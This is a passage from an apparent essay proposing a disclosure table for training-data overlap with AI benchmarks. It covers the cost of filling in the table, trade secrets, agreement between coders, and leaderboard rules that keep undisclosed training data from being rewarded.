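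The developers could improve the claim without anyone else disclosing anything. They could ask people outside the original group to film 100 new home videos after all three models are finished. The entries for item, source, dataset and time would then be "absent, checked" in every column, replacing six of the twelve "unknown" entries. The entries for class and task format would stay the same, as would those for annotation style if the annotators kept the old guidelines.

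### Cost

Developers can fill in most rows by reading documents and comparing lists. Searching a very large training set for near-copies takes the most resources, and developers who can't do it can enter "absent, unchecked" or "unknown". Public tools can help with some of the work. Infini-gram mini's Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System publishes contamination figures for benchmarks in several open training collections, and anyone can submit another benchmark.

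Benchmark makers could reduce the work further by publishing the test's identifiers, sources, class definitions, annotation guidelines and recording dates once, for use in every comparison. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that records of each item and its origin help developers filter tests out of training data and make outside audits cheaper. Publishing the items themselves is riskier than publishing identifiers and guidelines, because the items may end up in someone's training data.

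Reuel and colleagues designed their documentation system to accept partial records because, they note, developers have seldom adopted documentation that requires them to fill in new forms by hand. The proposed table should also accept partial records, with any empty cell counting as "unknown".

Developers would also have to fill in the table again for each release, because a new version may have new training data. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within ten model families and counted 38 disclosures lost and 28 gained. They carried an earlier disclosure forward only if the later documents explicitly confirmed that it still applied, and the table needs the same rule.

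Nobody has tested whether two people would fill in the table alike. Results from Angulo and colleagues suggest that they might not. On individual fields, agreement between their two coders, corrected for chance, ranged from 0 to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the fields with the most disagreement, the coders often differed about whether the field applied or what counted as enough detail. Their task was harder than filling in this table, because they had to infer the answers from documents others had written for other purposes. But "annotation style" and "class" still leave room for judgement, so several developers and outside auditors should test the table before any journal or leaderboard makes it compulsory.

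### Trade secrets

A developer discloses less by filling in the table than by listing datasets. They can enter "present" for source without naming the dataset, its price or its share of the training mixture. If even that entry is sensitive, for example because it would expose a licensing deal, the developer can enter "unknown" and give confidentiality as the reason.

Wan and colleagues generally award a point when a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the obligation. That makes sense for an index of companies' openness. In an overlap table, however, the entry must stay "unknown", because readers still can't tell whether the training data overlapped with the test, even if the company had a good reason not to disclose it.

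An outside auditor with confidential access to the training data could replace some of these entries with "absent, checked". Such access seems rare. None of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit named an independent party with direct access to the pretraining data.

Secret tests are another option when training data must stay secret. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will begin with vision-language models in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. This should keep the test items out of training without requiring developers to disclose anything. The organizers would still need to publish at least an outline of the classes, sources and task formats so that anyone could fill in the other rows.

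### Avoiding a reward for silence

A reporting standard can do harm if it makes a model with undisclosed training data look better than one that reports overlap with the test. MTEB's first leaderboard filter had this problem. MVEB avoids it by marking undisclosed training data "NA".

The proposed table's main safeguard is that only an "absent" entry allows the label "zero-shot". A developer who discloses nothing can still publish the score but can't call it zero-shot with respect to anything. One who discloses a shared source can still claim that the items and the dataset were absent. Leaderboards should also never treat "unknown" as better than "present" when ranking or filtering models. A filter for models that have not trained on a benchmark's source should exclude both.

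These rules create a different temptation, which is to enter "absent, unchecked" everywhere, since that takes no work and permits the zero-shot label. Leaderboards could therefore display checked and unchecked claims separately, and developers should have to give their reason for each unchecked one. A program can catch some weak entries. For instance, if nobody monitored the barrier around a model, the software that accompanies Angulo and colleagues' form flags the claim that the model could not obtain answers during a test.

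This table makes missing claims easy to notice, but it can't prevent false ones. Angulo and colleagues concede the same about their form. The table does make false claims easier to refute. "Zero-shot" alone can mean so many things that its user can nearly always defend it, whereas a single matching video is enough to disprove "item: absent, checked".
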